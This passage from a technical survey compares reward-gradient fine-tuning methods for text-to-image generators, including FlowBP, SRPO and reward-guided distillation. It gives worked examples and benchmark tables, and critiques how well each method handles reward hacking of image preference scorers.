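The fresh velocities have the same values as the cached ones, so the sum equals the real image exactly and needs no connector. Its gradient is the same as DRTune's without the early stop. The method differs from DRTune in which steps it trains, and with one active step it would be SDO.

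**FlowBP-Bridge** splits the same replayed chain at a random step and lets some gradient cross, with at least one active step on each side.

**FlowBP-Lagrange** keeps LeapAlign's two jumps and connectors but computes each jump by fitting a polynomial through several velocities and integrating it. In the one-pixel example, a jump from step 4 to step 1 with one velocity lands at 0.25, while the sampler reached 0.42. Using the velocities at steps 4 and 2, with weights 0.19 and 0.56, the jump lands at 0.50, which reduces the error from 0.17 to 0.07. In the backward pass, the extra velocities get only a quarter of their weight, because large corrections made training unstable.

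The table shows each method applied to the four-step chain, with one possible draw of its random choices. We use $\alpha = 0.3$ for LeapAlign and FlowBP-Bridge and $\alpha = 0.1$ for FlowBP-Lagrange. The last column gives the derivative in the one-pixel model, where the exact value is $-0.42$.

| Method | Scored image | Direct terms kept | Nested terms kept | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | Finished | $-0.25(G_1+G_2+G_3+G_4)$ | All 11 | $-0.42$ |
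| DRaFT, $K=1$ | Finished | $-0.25G_1$ | None | $-0.11$ |
| ReFL, stopping at step 2 | Estimate | $-0.5G_2$ | None | $-0.28$ |
| SDO, step 4 | Finished | $-0.25G_4$ | None | $-0.25$ |
| DRTune run to the end, or FlowBP-Sparse, steps 4 and 2 | Finished | $-0.25(G_4+G_2)$ | None | $-0.39$ |
| LeapAlign, $4\to2\to0$ | Finished | $-0.5(G_4+G_2)$ | $0.075\,J_2G_4$ | $-0.71$ |
| FlowBP-Bridge, steps 4 and 2, split at 2 | Finished | $-0.25(G_4+G_2)$ | $0.019\,J_2G_4$ | $-0.37$ |
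| FlowBP-Lagrange, $4\to1\to0$ | Finished | $-0.19G_4-0.14G_2-0.25G_1$ | $0.025\,J_1(0.19G_4+0.14G_2)$ | $-0.37$ |

The sizes in the last column matter less than they appear to, because Adam cancels most constant factors. In a real network, the mix of $G$ terms determines the direction of the update. DRaFT uses only the term from step 1, ReFL uses one from a late step, and the others include a term from step 4, the noisiest step. No method keeps more than two of the 11 nested terms.

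FlowBP can train any step, but Wang and colleagues pick the active steps of FlowBP-Sparse and FlowBP-Bridge with a strong bias toward the clean end, so early steps get less training than this draw suggests. In FlowBP-Sparse on FLUX.1-dev, a single draw has about a 4 percent chance of picking one of the first 13 of the 25 steps, and each update makes three draws. On the other two models the chance is about 15 percent.

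### Results on three flow-matching models

Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 250 updates, and FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base for 300 each, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They scored images for 400 held-out prompts. They did not use PickScore as a training reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1, SD 3.5 Medium | HPSv2.1, FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1, FLUX.2-Klein | PickScore, SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore, FLUX.1-dev | PickScore, FLUX.2-Klein |
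|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.287 | 22.50 | 22.59 | 22.32 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.427 | 23.40 | 23.69 | 23.60 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 | 0.390 | 0.423 | 23.35 | 23.63 | 23.63 |
| DRTune | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.412 | 23.29 | 23.67 | 23.57 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.425 | 23.31 | 23.62 | 23.49 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.438 | 23.41 | 23.75 | 23.84 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.439 | 23.41 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
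| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 | 0.413 | 0.432 | 23.50 | 23.78 | 23.69 |

Most of the improvement comes from reward training of any kind. ReFL, the oldest and simplest method, raised HPSv2.1 on FLUX.1-dev by 0.091, and the best of the new variants added another 0.020. On PickScore, ReFL gained 0.9 to 1.3, and the best variant beat it by about 0.10 on the first two models and 0.24 on FLUX.2-Klein. Two LeapAlign runs that should have matched differed by 0.20, so no single margin here is convincing. But all three FlowBP variants beat ReFL on both measures on all three models, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

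LeapAlign did worse here than in its developers' tests. It scored below ReFL on PickScore for every model, and on HPSv2.1 for FLUX.2-Klein. It beat ReFL on ImageReward for every model, by 0.03 to 0.06.

Tuning may account for part of FlowBP's lead. The baselines used one setting for all three models, while the FlowBP variants changed the number of active steps, the late bias and the size of the nested term from model to model. FlowBP-Bridge set $\alpha$ to 0.3, 0.1 and 1.0, so it passed the nested term at full strength on FLUX.2-Klein, even though the ablations on FLUX.1-dev had suggested that strong coupling does harm.

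#### The effect of scoring the finished image

In the most informative ablation, Wang and colleagues changed only the reward model's input. They gave ReFL and DRTune the replayed chain of FlowBP-Sparse, so that the reward model scored the finished image instead of an estimate. On FLUX.1-dev, ReFL's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.393 to 0.399 and DRTune's from 0.392 to 0.400. All the held-out scores rose too. The modified ReFL reached 23.81 on PickScore, higher than any of the three new variants, although it still trained only one late step. Its ImageReward score of 1.41 was below their 1.47 to 1.52.

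A second experiment tracks how far LeapAlign's jumps miss the finished image during training. In one plotted interval, large misses coincided with a collapse in reward. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that the misses caused the collapse. FlowBP-Lagrange kept the misses smaller.

#### GenEval without GenEval prompts

Layout gives the sharpest disagreement between the two groups. In this comparison all methods trained on ordinary preference prompts, and the GenEval scores on FLUX.1-dev were:

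| Method | GenEval, overall | Two objects | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.3 | 76.5 | 17.8 | 40.3 |
| ReFL | 65.9 | 77.3 | 22.3 | 47.8 |
| DRaFT-LV | 68.3 | 86.4 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| DRTune | 66.8 | 80.6 | 20.8 | 51.5 |
| LeapAlign | 67.4 | 84.1 | 22.3 | 49.5 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 68.2 | 84.9 | 22.0 | 52.3 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 68.8 | 85.1 | 27.3 | 55.5 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 69.9 | 85.1 | 23.8 | 60.0 |

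On GenEval, DRaFT-LV, which backpropagates only through the last step, beat DRTune, LeapAlign and FlowBP-Sparse, which can all train early steps. Most of these gaps are close to the sampling error of an overall score, which is about one percentage point because GenEval uses 553 prompts with four images each. The gap was larger on attribute binding, where FlowBP-Lagrange led DRaFT-LV by 10 points.

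LeapAlign's larger lead in the earlier test came from training on GenEval-style prompts. Many images generated from these prompts have layout errors, which training can correct if the reward model detects them. With ordinary prompts, a preference score mostly rewards style, so a gradient that reaches the early steps carries little information about where objects belong. In the symmetry experiment, the reward also depended on layout for every image. How much a method gains from training early steps probably depends on the reward and the prompts at least as much as on the method.

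Neither Liang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured diversity or asked people to compare the images. Their evidence against reward hacking is that held-out scores rose along with HPSv2.1. ImageReward is a stronger check than PickScore, which shares a CLIP model with HPSv2.1, but neither held-out score can detect mode collapse.

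## SRPO: known noise for early steps and relative rewards

FlowBP replays a stored sampling run so that the reward model can score the finished image while any step trains. Nine months earlier, a group at Tencent had reached a similar result more simply. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce Direct-Align, which adds noise to a finished image so that the exact noise to remove is known. Their full method, SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), also scores each image against two versions of its prompt and trains on the difference between the two scores.

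### Removing noise that the program already knows

An update starts by sampling an image $x_0$ without recording gradients. The program draws noise $\epsilon$ and forms $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$, as in pretraining. Because it knows $\epsilon$, it could recover $x_0$ exactly at any noise level, but the result would contain no network output and so nothing to train. Direct-Align therefore leaves a small part of the noise, $\Delta\sigma$, to the network:

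$$\tilde{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

Setting $\Delta\sigma = \sigma_t$ gives ReFL's one-step estimate $\hat{x}_0$. For smaller values, substituting the formula for $x_t$ shows that the scored image is a weighted average of the real image and ReFL's estimate:

$$\tilde{x}_0 = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sigma_t}\right)x_0 + \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sigma_t}\,\hat{x}_0.$$

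Suppose a latent value is 1 in the finished image, and the network's blurry one-step estimate at a noise level of 0.95 is 0.5. The reward model then receives 0.96 with $\Delta\sigma = 0.075$ and 0.99 with $\Delta\sigma = 0.025$.

Shen and colleagues compare the two estimates visually on FLUX.1-dev, using model weights of 0.075 and 0.025. Ordinary one-step predictions show artefacts through much of the sampling chain. Direct-Align recovers the coarse structure within the first 5 percent of the steps, and by 25 percent its images are almost indistinguishable from the originals. The smaller weight gives better images. If those weights are $\Delta\sigma$, the formula should give a near-perfect image even at 5 percent, so the implementation may differ slightly from it.

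Since $x_t$ is a constant in the backward pass, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta r = -\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial \tilde{x}_0}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

This is ReFL's gradient with $\Delta\sigma$ in place of $\sigma_t$, except that the reward model's derivative is evaluated at an almost exact copy of the finished image. In a flow-matching model, the equivalent formula weights the velocity's derivative by $\Delta\sigma$ at every noise level. DRTune keeps the same direct term for a step of that length, and both methods ignore how later steps would respond to a change at an early one. DRaFT-LV also adds noise to finished images, but only at the lowest level, and the network has to remove all of that noise.

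In their experiments, Shen and colleagues noticed that Direct-Align tends, as a side effect, to fit the images it trains on, as supervised fine-tuning does. The formula suggests that this happens because a reward model that scores the clean image higher than one with a little prediction error will push the network to predict the added noise more accurately, which is also the goal of ordinary pretraining.

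Shen and colleagues used this property to replace the generated images with real photographs, which made the trained generator's pictures even more realistic. They say in the training notes for their code that fewer than 1,500 photographs are enough for FLUX.1-dev. Some of that gain must come from the photographs and not the reward. To show that the reward matters too, they compared runs using a plain CLIP score with runs using preference rewards, but they present this comparison only as example images.

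### Discounting the late steps

For each image, the program adds noise at several neighbouring levels, estimates the original image from each noisy version, and accumulates the gradients. A discount factor $\lambda(t)$ reduces the contribution of the late steps, where Shen and colleagues expect the most reward hacking.

Reward hacking is probably easier at late steps because the network's input contains nearly the whole image, so the network can respond to fine details, including ones that happen to raise the reward. At a noise level of 0.95, the input contains very little of the image, so the network can learn only changes that suit the many images compatible with the same noisy latent.

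To test the effect of the training interval, the SRPO paper compares three generators trained with Direct-Align on PickScore, with no discount. One trained on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels (the early steps), one on the cleanest quarter (the late steps) and one on all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators looked at an image from each generator and marked the worst one as hacked if any looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. The generator trained on late steps received far more marks than the one trained on early steps, and the one trained on all steps also received a considerable number. Because the annotators only compared the three generators with each other, the test doesn't show that training on early steps is free of hacking.

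In a separate ablation, removing either the early steps or the discount made the images less natural. Without the discount they became oversaturated, with unnatural textures.

The training notes also warn against using steps that are too early, because noise levels above 0.99 distort the structure of the picture. They recommend the early-to-middle part of sampling, a batch size of about 32 and a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$.

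### Scoring one image against two prompts

A CLIP-based score is proportional to $f(x)\cdot C$, where $f(x)$ is the image vector and $C$ the text vector, so changing the text changes which features of the image earn a higher score. Shen and colleagues put control words in front of the prompt. One version asks for the wanted quality and gives the vector $C_1$, while the other names an unwanted quality and gives $C_2$. The reward is

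$$r_1 - r_2 = f(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2).$$

Take the prompt "A young girl riding a gray wolf in a dark forest", once with "Realistic photo" in front and once with "CG Render". Suppose the image vector has only three features: colour saturation $s$, the match to the girl and the wolf $m$, and photographic texture $p$. The scorer might then give

$$r_1 = 0.6s + 0.7m + 0.4p, \qquad r_2 = 0.6s + 0.7m - 0.4p.$$

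The difference is $0.8p$. The scorer's liking for saturated colour has disappeared, and training pushes only toward photographic texture.

The subtraction also removes the match to the prompt, because it cancels whatever the two texts share, whether a flaw or a useful preference. One remedy is to scale the two rewards differently. Shen and colleagues also suggest a formula like classifier-free guidance, $f(x)\cdot\big((1-k)C_2 + kC_1\big)$. With $k=2$ in the example, the reward becomes $0.6s + 0.7m + 1.2p$, which keeps the original preferences and triples the weight on texture.

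A bias cancels only if it is equally strong under both texts. If the scorer gave colour strength $s$ a weight of 0.7 under "CG Render" and 0.5 under "Realistic photo", the difference would contain $-0.2s$ and training would make the pictures duller. The subtraction also leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a pattern that moves the image vector along $C_1 - C_2$ would still earn a reward even if it made the picture look no more like a photograph.

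The more common remedy is to combine several scorers. For example, CLIP similarity gives higher scores to underexposed pictures, which can offset HPSv2.1's bias toward saturated ones. Shen and colleagues argue that such a mixture only balances one bias against another.

**Placing the penalty at a different step.** Because Direct-Align knows the noise, it can also run a short step in the other direction, toward more noise, and recover the image from there. This is the inversion branch. The two branches score

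$$r_1\!\left(\frac{a - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta}{\alpha_t}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad r_2\!\left(\frac{b + \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta}{\alpha_t}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ collect everything that doesn't depend on the weights. The network's output has the opposite sign in the inversion branch, so raising $r_2$ there pushes the network away from images that score well for the unwanted quality. The reward and the penalty can then act at different noise levels. Computing both on the same image gave slightly less realism and texture, but the results were close.

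Each branch has its own discount. The notes recommend weighting the reward slightly more than the penalty where the layout could get worse, and slightly less to prevent oversaturated colour.

### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward, on prompts from HPDv2. The direct-gradient methods ran on 32 Nvidia H20 GPUs and sampled in 25 steps. DanceGRPO, the policy-gradient method in the comparison, ran on 16 GPUs with its official settings. Training with SRPO took ten minutes, or 5.3 GPU hours.

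In the human evaluation, ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images they rated "excellent" for realism, for aesthetics and overall.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | – |
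| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.18 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.22 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 5.3 |

SRPO's ratings are about 4 to 5.5 times the base model's, a margin far too large to be due to chance. Direct-Align on its own scored below the base model on all three ratings, which Shen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The gain therefore came from adding the relative reward, not from training early steps alone.

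The automatic scores are consistent with the cancellation in the example. SRPO did not raise the ordinary HPSv2.1 score, although HPSv2.1 was its reward model, and it slightly lowered the score on GenEval, which tests prompt-following.

Shen and colleagues claim that SRPO trains 75 times more efficiently than DanceGRPO, though their GPU hours give a ratio of about 90. Neither figure measures the time to reach a given score, because SRPO did not raise the training reward. ReFL, another direct-gradient method, allows a fairer comparison because it reached the same HPSv2.1 score as DanceGRPO, in a thirtieth of the GPU time. That speedup is about as large as AlignProp's over DDPO in 2023, but the score rose by less than 0.01. Shen and colleagues also report that direct-gradient methods visibly changed FLUX's images within 30 updates, while GRPO needed more than 100.

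**Weak baselines.** ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by only 0.009 here, whereas Wang and colleagues raised it by 0.091 in 2026 with ReFL on the same base model. The group at Tencent wrote its own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and the versions that SRPO beat in the table seem to have been trained very little. Stronger training might have helped or hurt their ratings.

The annotators' realism guidelines list oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, odd highlights at the edges of objects and overly simple textures. An image loses a grade for each fault that stands out against the other images. These are largely the faults that a "Realistic photo" control word should remove, so the test closely matches the training goal. Three quarters of the prompts came from the animation, concept-art and painting categories, and these may not call for a realistic picture. The annotators also graded how well each image matched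 its prompt, but the results table omits those grades.

### Other control words and other rewards

The control words can also change brightness or move the generator toward a style. Their effect depends on how well the reward model has learned the word. "Painting", the most frequent of these words in the HPDv2 training prompts, worked best. "Cyberpunk" is much rarer, and training on it produced grid-like artefacts and little improvement in human ratings. Combining a rare word with common ones helped, so the comic style used "anime", "comic" and "digital painting" together. For a Renaissance style, users still had to include the style word in their prompts after training.

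SRPO improved realism and detail with HPSv2.1, PickScore and plain CLIP. The improvement was smallest with CLIP, which has not learned human preferences. Training with PickScore was faster and steadier than with HPSv2.1 and gave images of similar quality. According to the training notes, however, PickScore may do worse because the control words suit HPSv2.1.

Some scorers, such as aesthetic predictors, don't use the prompt, so adding control words to it can't change their scores. For these scorers, Shen and colleagues add a little noise to the image and subtract the noisy image's score from the clean one's. In their samples, this reduced the overprocessed look that Direct-Align produced with the aesthetic predictor alone.

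### Does SRPO prevent reward hacking?

The training notes describe the method as "Free of Reward Hacking", and the paper supports this partly by noting that the HPSv2.1 score did not inflate. But the subtraction removes most of that score from the objective, so the score would stay flat even if the generator were exploiting what remained. The difference between the scores for "Realistic photo" and "CG Render", which rose from 0.463 to 0.505, is much closer to what SRPO maximizes. Any hacking would appear as a rise in this difference without a real gain in realism.

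The human ratings are better evidence. People found the pictures much more realistic, which shows that ten minutes of training did not produce the smooth, saturated look that preference rewards usually cause. The paper doesn't report longer runs, so the images might still deteriorate with more training, as they did in DRaFT's aesthetic run. It also doesn't report a diversity score, and a generator that became more realistic but less varied would get the same ratings.

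The "Cyberpunk" artefacts look like reward hacking, because the generator raised a score that the reward model could not judge properly. The notes also advise anyone reimplementing the code to switch off the inversion branch first and check that hacking appears, as a sign that the rest works. Direct-Align is therefore still prone to reward hacking without the penalty, and SRPO limits this with carefully chosen steps, discounts and control words.

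### Tests and use by others

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the SRPO model at its default settings alongside their own generator, RealGen, which also starts from FLUX.1-dev and is trained with GRPO to fool detectors of AI-made images. The table compares the models on realistic photographs. The Effort score is the probability that an image is real, according to a detector not used in RealGen's training. GPT-5 scored single images for realism and also chose the more realistic image in pairs. The RealGen row shows results without its optional prompt rewriting.

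| Model | Effort | GPT-5 score | Chosen over real photographs | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% | 0.312 | 13.58 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 18.4 | 79.4 | 37.6% | 0.308 | 12.50 |
| SRPO | 24.7 | 81.3 | 40.7% | 0.297 | 12.43 |
| RealGen | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% | 0.319 | 13.61 |

The test confirms that SRPO made FLUX.1-dev much more realistic. Shen and colleagues had also reported that SRPO clearly beat FLUX.1 Krea, a version of the model that its developers tuned for realism on a large, hand-picked set of images. In this test the two were close, with Krea winning 66.4 percent of its pairings with other models' images and SRPO winning 64.3 percent.

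Ye and colleagues also conclude that SRPO "still lacks in aesthetic quality", and both preference scores fell. Shen and colleagues' annotators found the opposite. Ye and colleagues note that a candid snapshot can look real and still get a low preference score, so the lower scores don't show which finding is right.

Tencent uses SRPO in its own products. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 80-billion-parameter model. Its developers train it on selected examples, then use DPO to remove distortions, then MixGRPO to improve prompt-following and looks. Near the end, they use SRPO together with an in-house method to improve realism and clarity. On 1,000 prompts, professional evaluators preferred the model to its predecessor by 14 percentage points, but the report does not measure how much of that came from SRPO. Several of SRPO's developers also worked on the model, so this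 is not independent adoption.

The model card from Shen and colleagues links to three reduced-precision versions of the released weights, made by other developers. According to the training notes, the model ranked first among open text-to-image models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in October 2025.

Later work on reward gradients has not tested SRPO. Liang et al. and Wang et al. both compare their methods with ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DRTune on FLUX.1-dev but not with SRPO, even though some of Wang's group work at Tencent.

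## Reward gradients in one-step and few-step generators

Distillation removes the long sampling chain that the methods so far have had to shorten, sample from or work around. A student network, usually started from the teacher's weights, learns to generate in one to four steps the kind of image its teacher generates in dozens. Developers distil generators mainly for speed, but the short chain also helps with reward gradients, because backpropagating through one or two network calls takes little memory and the gradient passes through few or no Jacobians. The distillation loss also limits how far the reward moves the student from the teacher, much as a KL penalty does.

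Students also have room to improve, because distillation usually costs some quality.

### Adding a reward to consistency distillation

Consistency distillation trains a network $f_\theta$ to jump from any point on a sampling path straight to the clean image at its end. Two points on the same path lead to the same image, so the loss compares the jumps from both:

$$L_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, d\big(f_\theta(x_t, c),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat x_s, c)\big) \big].$$

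Here $x_t$ is a real image with noise added, and $\hat x_s$ is the point on the path at a lower noise level $s$, as estimated by the teacher with one guided DDIM step. $d$ measures distance, and $\theta^-$ is a slowly moving average of the student's weights that receives no gradient.

The student's jump already gives a clean image, so Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, score that image and subtract the reward from the loss:

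$$L = L_{\text{CD}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(f_\theta(x_t, c),\, c)\,\big].$$

Adding a reward to consistency distillation requires no extra generator calls, because distillation already computes the student's prediction of the final image. The reward gradient passes through that one network call, as in ReFL. ReFL's predictions are blurry at high noise levels, but consistency distillation trains the student to predict a finished image even there. Reward gradients can therefore be used to train the student at high noise levels, where the image's layout is set.

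The group distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 10,000 updates on eight A100 GPUs, and trained a separate student with each of four rewards. The table gives results for four-step images. The HPSv2.1 score is the mean over the benchmark's four categories. FID compares the generated images with real photographs from MS-COCO, and lower is better. The last two columns are for students trained with a latent proxy of the reward, which is explained below.

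| Reward in training | HPSv2.1 | FID | HPSv2.1, with proxy | FID, with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (teacher, 50 steps) | 0.251 | 12.7 | – | – |
| None (student) | 0.202 | 19.1 | – | – |
| CLIP score | 0.275 | 19.2 | – | – |
| PickScore | 0.291 | 22.0 | 0.240 | 16.3 |
| ImageReward | 0.317 | 42.7 | 0.269 | 17.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.340 | 25.1 | 0.282 | 17.5 |

Distillation alone lowered the HPSv2.1 score by 0.049, and each reward more than made up for the drop. The three rewards trained on human preferences also raised the FID, and ImageReward raised it by far the most.

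Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared images for the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 test set. They preferred four-step images from the student trained on the CLIP score to the teacher's 50-step images 59.4 percent of the time, and to four-step images from the student trained without a reward 81.7 percent of the time. For the student trained on HPSv2.1, the figures were apparently 57.1 and 69.0 percent (the paper labels both students "CLIP", evidently by mistake). So people liked the CLIP student's images at least as well as the HPSv2.1 student's, although the CLIP student's images had much lower HPSv2.1 scores. The HPSv2.1 student did best on visual appeal but worse on matching the prompt.

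The CLIP student's two-step images also beat the teacher's 50-step images, which Li and colleagues describe as a 25-fold speedup. The reduction in network calls is probably closer to 50-fold, because a guided teacher calls its network twice per step, while the student takes the guidance weight as an input and so needs only one call.

#### A latent proxy for the reward

Training on ImageReward gave images with high-frequency noise. The remedy was a proxy reward model that scores latents. It combines CLIP's text encoder with a latent encoder that the group pretrained from scratch. Each iteration supplies three latents for a prompt: the real image, the student's output and the output of the averaged student. For each pair $(i,j)$, the proxy $R$ and the original reward model $r$ each give a probability that $i$ is the better image:

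$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i/\tau_R}}{e^{R_i/\tau_R} + e^{R_j/\tau_R}}, \qquad Q(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau_r}}{e^{r_i/\tau_r} + e^{r_j/\tau_r}},$$

where $\tau_R$ and $\tau_r$ are temperatures. The proxy trains to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ over the three pairs, with a stop-gradient on $Q$, and the student follows the gradient of the proxy. No gradient passes through the image decoder or the original scorer, which therefore need not be differentiable.

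The noise disappeared, and the FID fell below that of the student trained without a reward. Part of this improvement comes from weaker reward training, since the reward scores fell too. But the student trained on HPSv2.1 through the proxy scored slightly higher on HPSv2.1 than the CLIP student (0.282 against 0.275) and had a lower FID (17.5 against 19.2), so the proxy seems to do more than weaken the reward training.

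Li and colleagues suspect that HPSv2.1 didn't detect the noise because it shrinks images before scoring them, and they recommend that future reward models avoid resizing. Resizing can hide the noise, but it doesn't explain why the noise appears. When Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to extreme values with HPSv2.1, PickScore and the CLIP score, all of which shrink the image, none of the students produced the noise.

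### A reward with a divergence penalty

Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, starts from a one-step generator $x_0 = g_\theta(z, c)$ that has already been through distillation, and minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}[-r(x_0, c)] + \beta \int_0^T w(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_t|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t|c)\big)\,dt.$$

The penalty compares the student's and teacher's images after adding noise to both, at every noise level. On clean images the KL divergence is hard to work with, because neither probability is available and realistic images fill only a thin slice of the space of all pixels. Noise spreads both distributions out, and a diffusion model can then estimate their scores. (A score here is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image, equal to $-\epsilon_\theta/\sigma_t$ for a network that predicts noise.)

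Only the difference between the two scores enters the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\!\nabla r(x_0,c) + \beta\,w(t)\left(\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\!\big(s_\theta(x_t) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)\big)\right].$$

The pretrained teacher supplies $s_{\text{teacher}}$. Nobody has the student's own score $s_\theta$, so a third network learns it. Training alternates between two phases:

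1. Generate images with the student, add noise, and train the third network to denoise them, as in pretraining.
2. Generate new images, compute the reward gradient and the difference between the two scores, and update the student.

Training uses prompts but no real images. It does have to hold three generators in memory, along with the reward model.

The optimum differs from the tilted distribution because adding noise reduces the KL divergence between the student and the teacher, which makes the penalty weaker than an ordinary KL penalty for the same $\beta$. In the one-dimensional example from the section on Adjoint Matching, the teacher draws from a standard normal distribution, the reward is $r(x)=x$ and $\beta=0.5$, and the tilted distribution has mean 2. A student with mean $\mu$ and variance 1 has mean $\alpha_t\mu$ after noising, so the KL divergence at that noise level is $\alpha_t^2\mu^2/2$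 instead of $\mu^2/2$. If the weights $w(t)$ add up to 1 and $\alpha_t^2$ averages one half, the best mean is 4.

#### What the reward added

Luo trained one-step versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and of PixelArt-α, a transformer with 0.6 billion parameters, using ImageReward. The table shows the PixelArt-α runs on 1,000 MS-COCO prompts. Luo trained all the one-step models with a guidance scale of 4.5.

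| Model | ImageReward (trained on) | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 25 steps | 0.82 | 6.01 | 0.227 | 31.20 |
| One step, no reward | 0.74 | 5.91 | 0.225 | 31.04 |
| One step, reward weight 1 | 0.85 | 6.03 | 0.224 | 30.76 |
| One step, reward weight 10 | 1.24 | 6.19 | 0.225 | 30.80 |

The largest reward weight raised ImageReward by 0.50 and the aesthetic score by 0.28 over the student trained without a reward. PickScore, also a held-out reward, did not change, and the match to the prompt got slightly worse. On the HPSv2 benchmark, the best one-step model scored 0.2848 and its 25-step teacher 0.2825. The unchanged PickScore does not support Luo's view that the rise in other scores is evidence that the training generalizes.

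Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed far larger weights. Increasing the weight from 0 to 1,000 raised ImageReward from 0.29 to 0.82 and the aesthetic score from 5.26 to 5.78. PickScore rose only from 0.216 to 0.219.

### Guidance as a reward

Luo also shows that distilling from a guided teacher amounts to training on a reward. Take as the reward

$$r(x_0, c) = \int_0^T w(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t|c)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)}\,dt,$$

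which is high for images that the teacher finds more likely with the prompt than without it. Its gradient is the difference between the teacher's scores with and without the prompt. Substituting it into $\nabla_\theta L$ leaves the penalty term alone, with the teacher's score replaced by

$$s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t|\varnothing) + \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\big(s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t|c) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t|\varnothing)\big).$$

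This is classifier-free guidance with scale $1+1/\beta$. A scale of 4.5 therefore corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.29$, and a larger scale corresponds to a weaker penalty.

Luo goes further and calls guidance a kind of reward training at sampling time, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The guided score at each noise level belongs to a tilted version of that level's distribution, and these tilted versions are generally not noised copies of any single distribution of clean images. Ordinary guided sampling therefore need not produce the tilted distribution for this reward. Distillation does have a reward objective, and the trained student is a compromise across noise levels.

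The guidance reward also behaves like a reward in practice and has its own bias. Luo's students trained on guidance alone produced samples with oversized objects and poor backgrounds. Training on ImageReward alone gave vivid colours and small objects, and samples from students trained on both looked best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reward weight of 100, raising the guidance scale from 1.5 to 4.5 improved the CLIP score from 30.33 to 31.00 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.44 to 5.30.

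### Dropping the distillation loss

*Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that if guidance is already a reward, the rest of the distillation loss is a compute-heavy way to regularize training, and that simpler ways work better. Its method, first called R0 and later Reward-Instruct, drops the distillation loss.

Their main evidence comes from rerunning Diff-Instruct++. The reward gradient was much larger than the divergence gradient throughout training, and the two pointed in increasingly different directions. They conclude that the reward drives the updates and that the divergence term increasingly acts to limit reward hacking.

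That evidence is weaker than it looks. At the optimum of any penalized objective, the reward and penalty gradients cancel on average, so the penalty gradient is expected to oppose the reward gradient. A reward gradient that stays much larger means that the run is far from this balance, as expected with a large reward weight. With a smaller weight, the divergence term could matter a great deal.

They also report that both Diff-Instruct++ and reward-guided consistency distillation collapsed when the reward was HPSv2.1. Yet Li and colleagues had trained their own student on HPSv2.1, and people preferred its images to the teacher's. Their samples showed repeated objects and heavy colour only at extreme reward weights. The collapse probably depends on the reward's weight as well as on which reward is used.

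#### How Reward-Instruct works

The generator starts from pretrained diffusion weights and runs for a few steps, four in the main examples. By default, training treats all the steps as one function and differentiates through them together. Each step is

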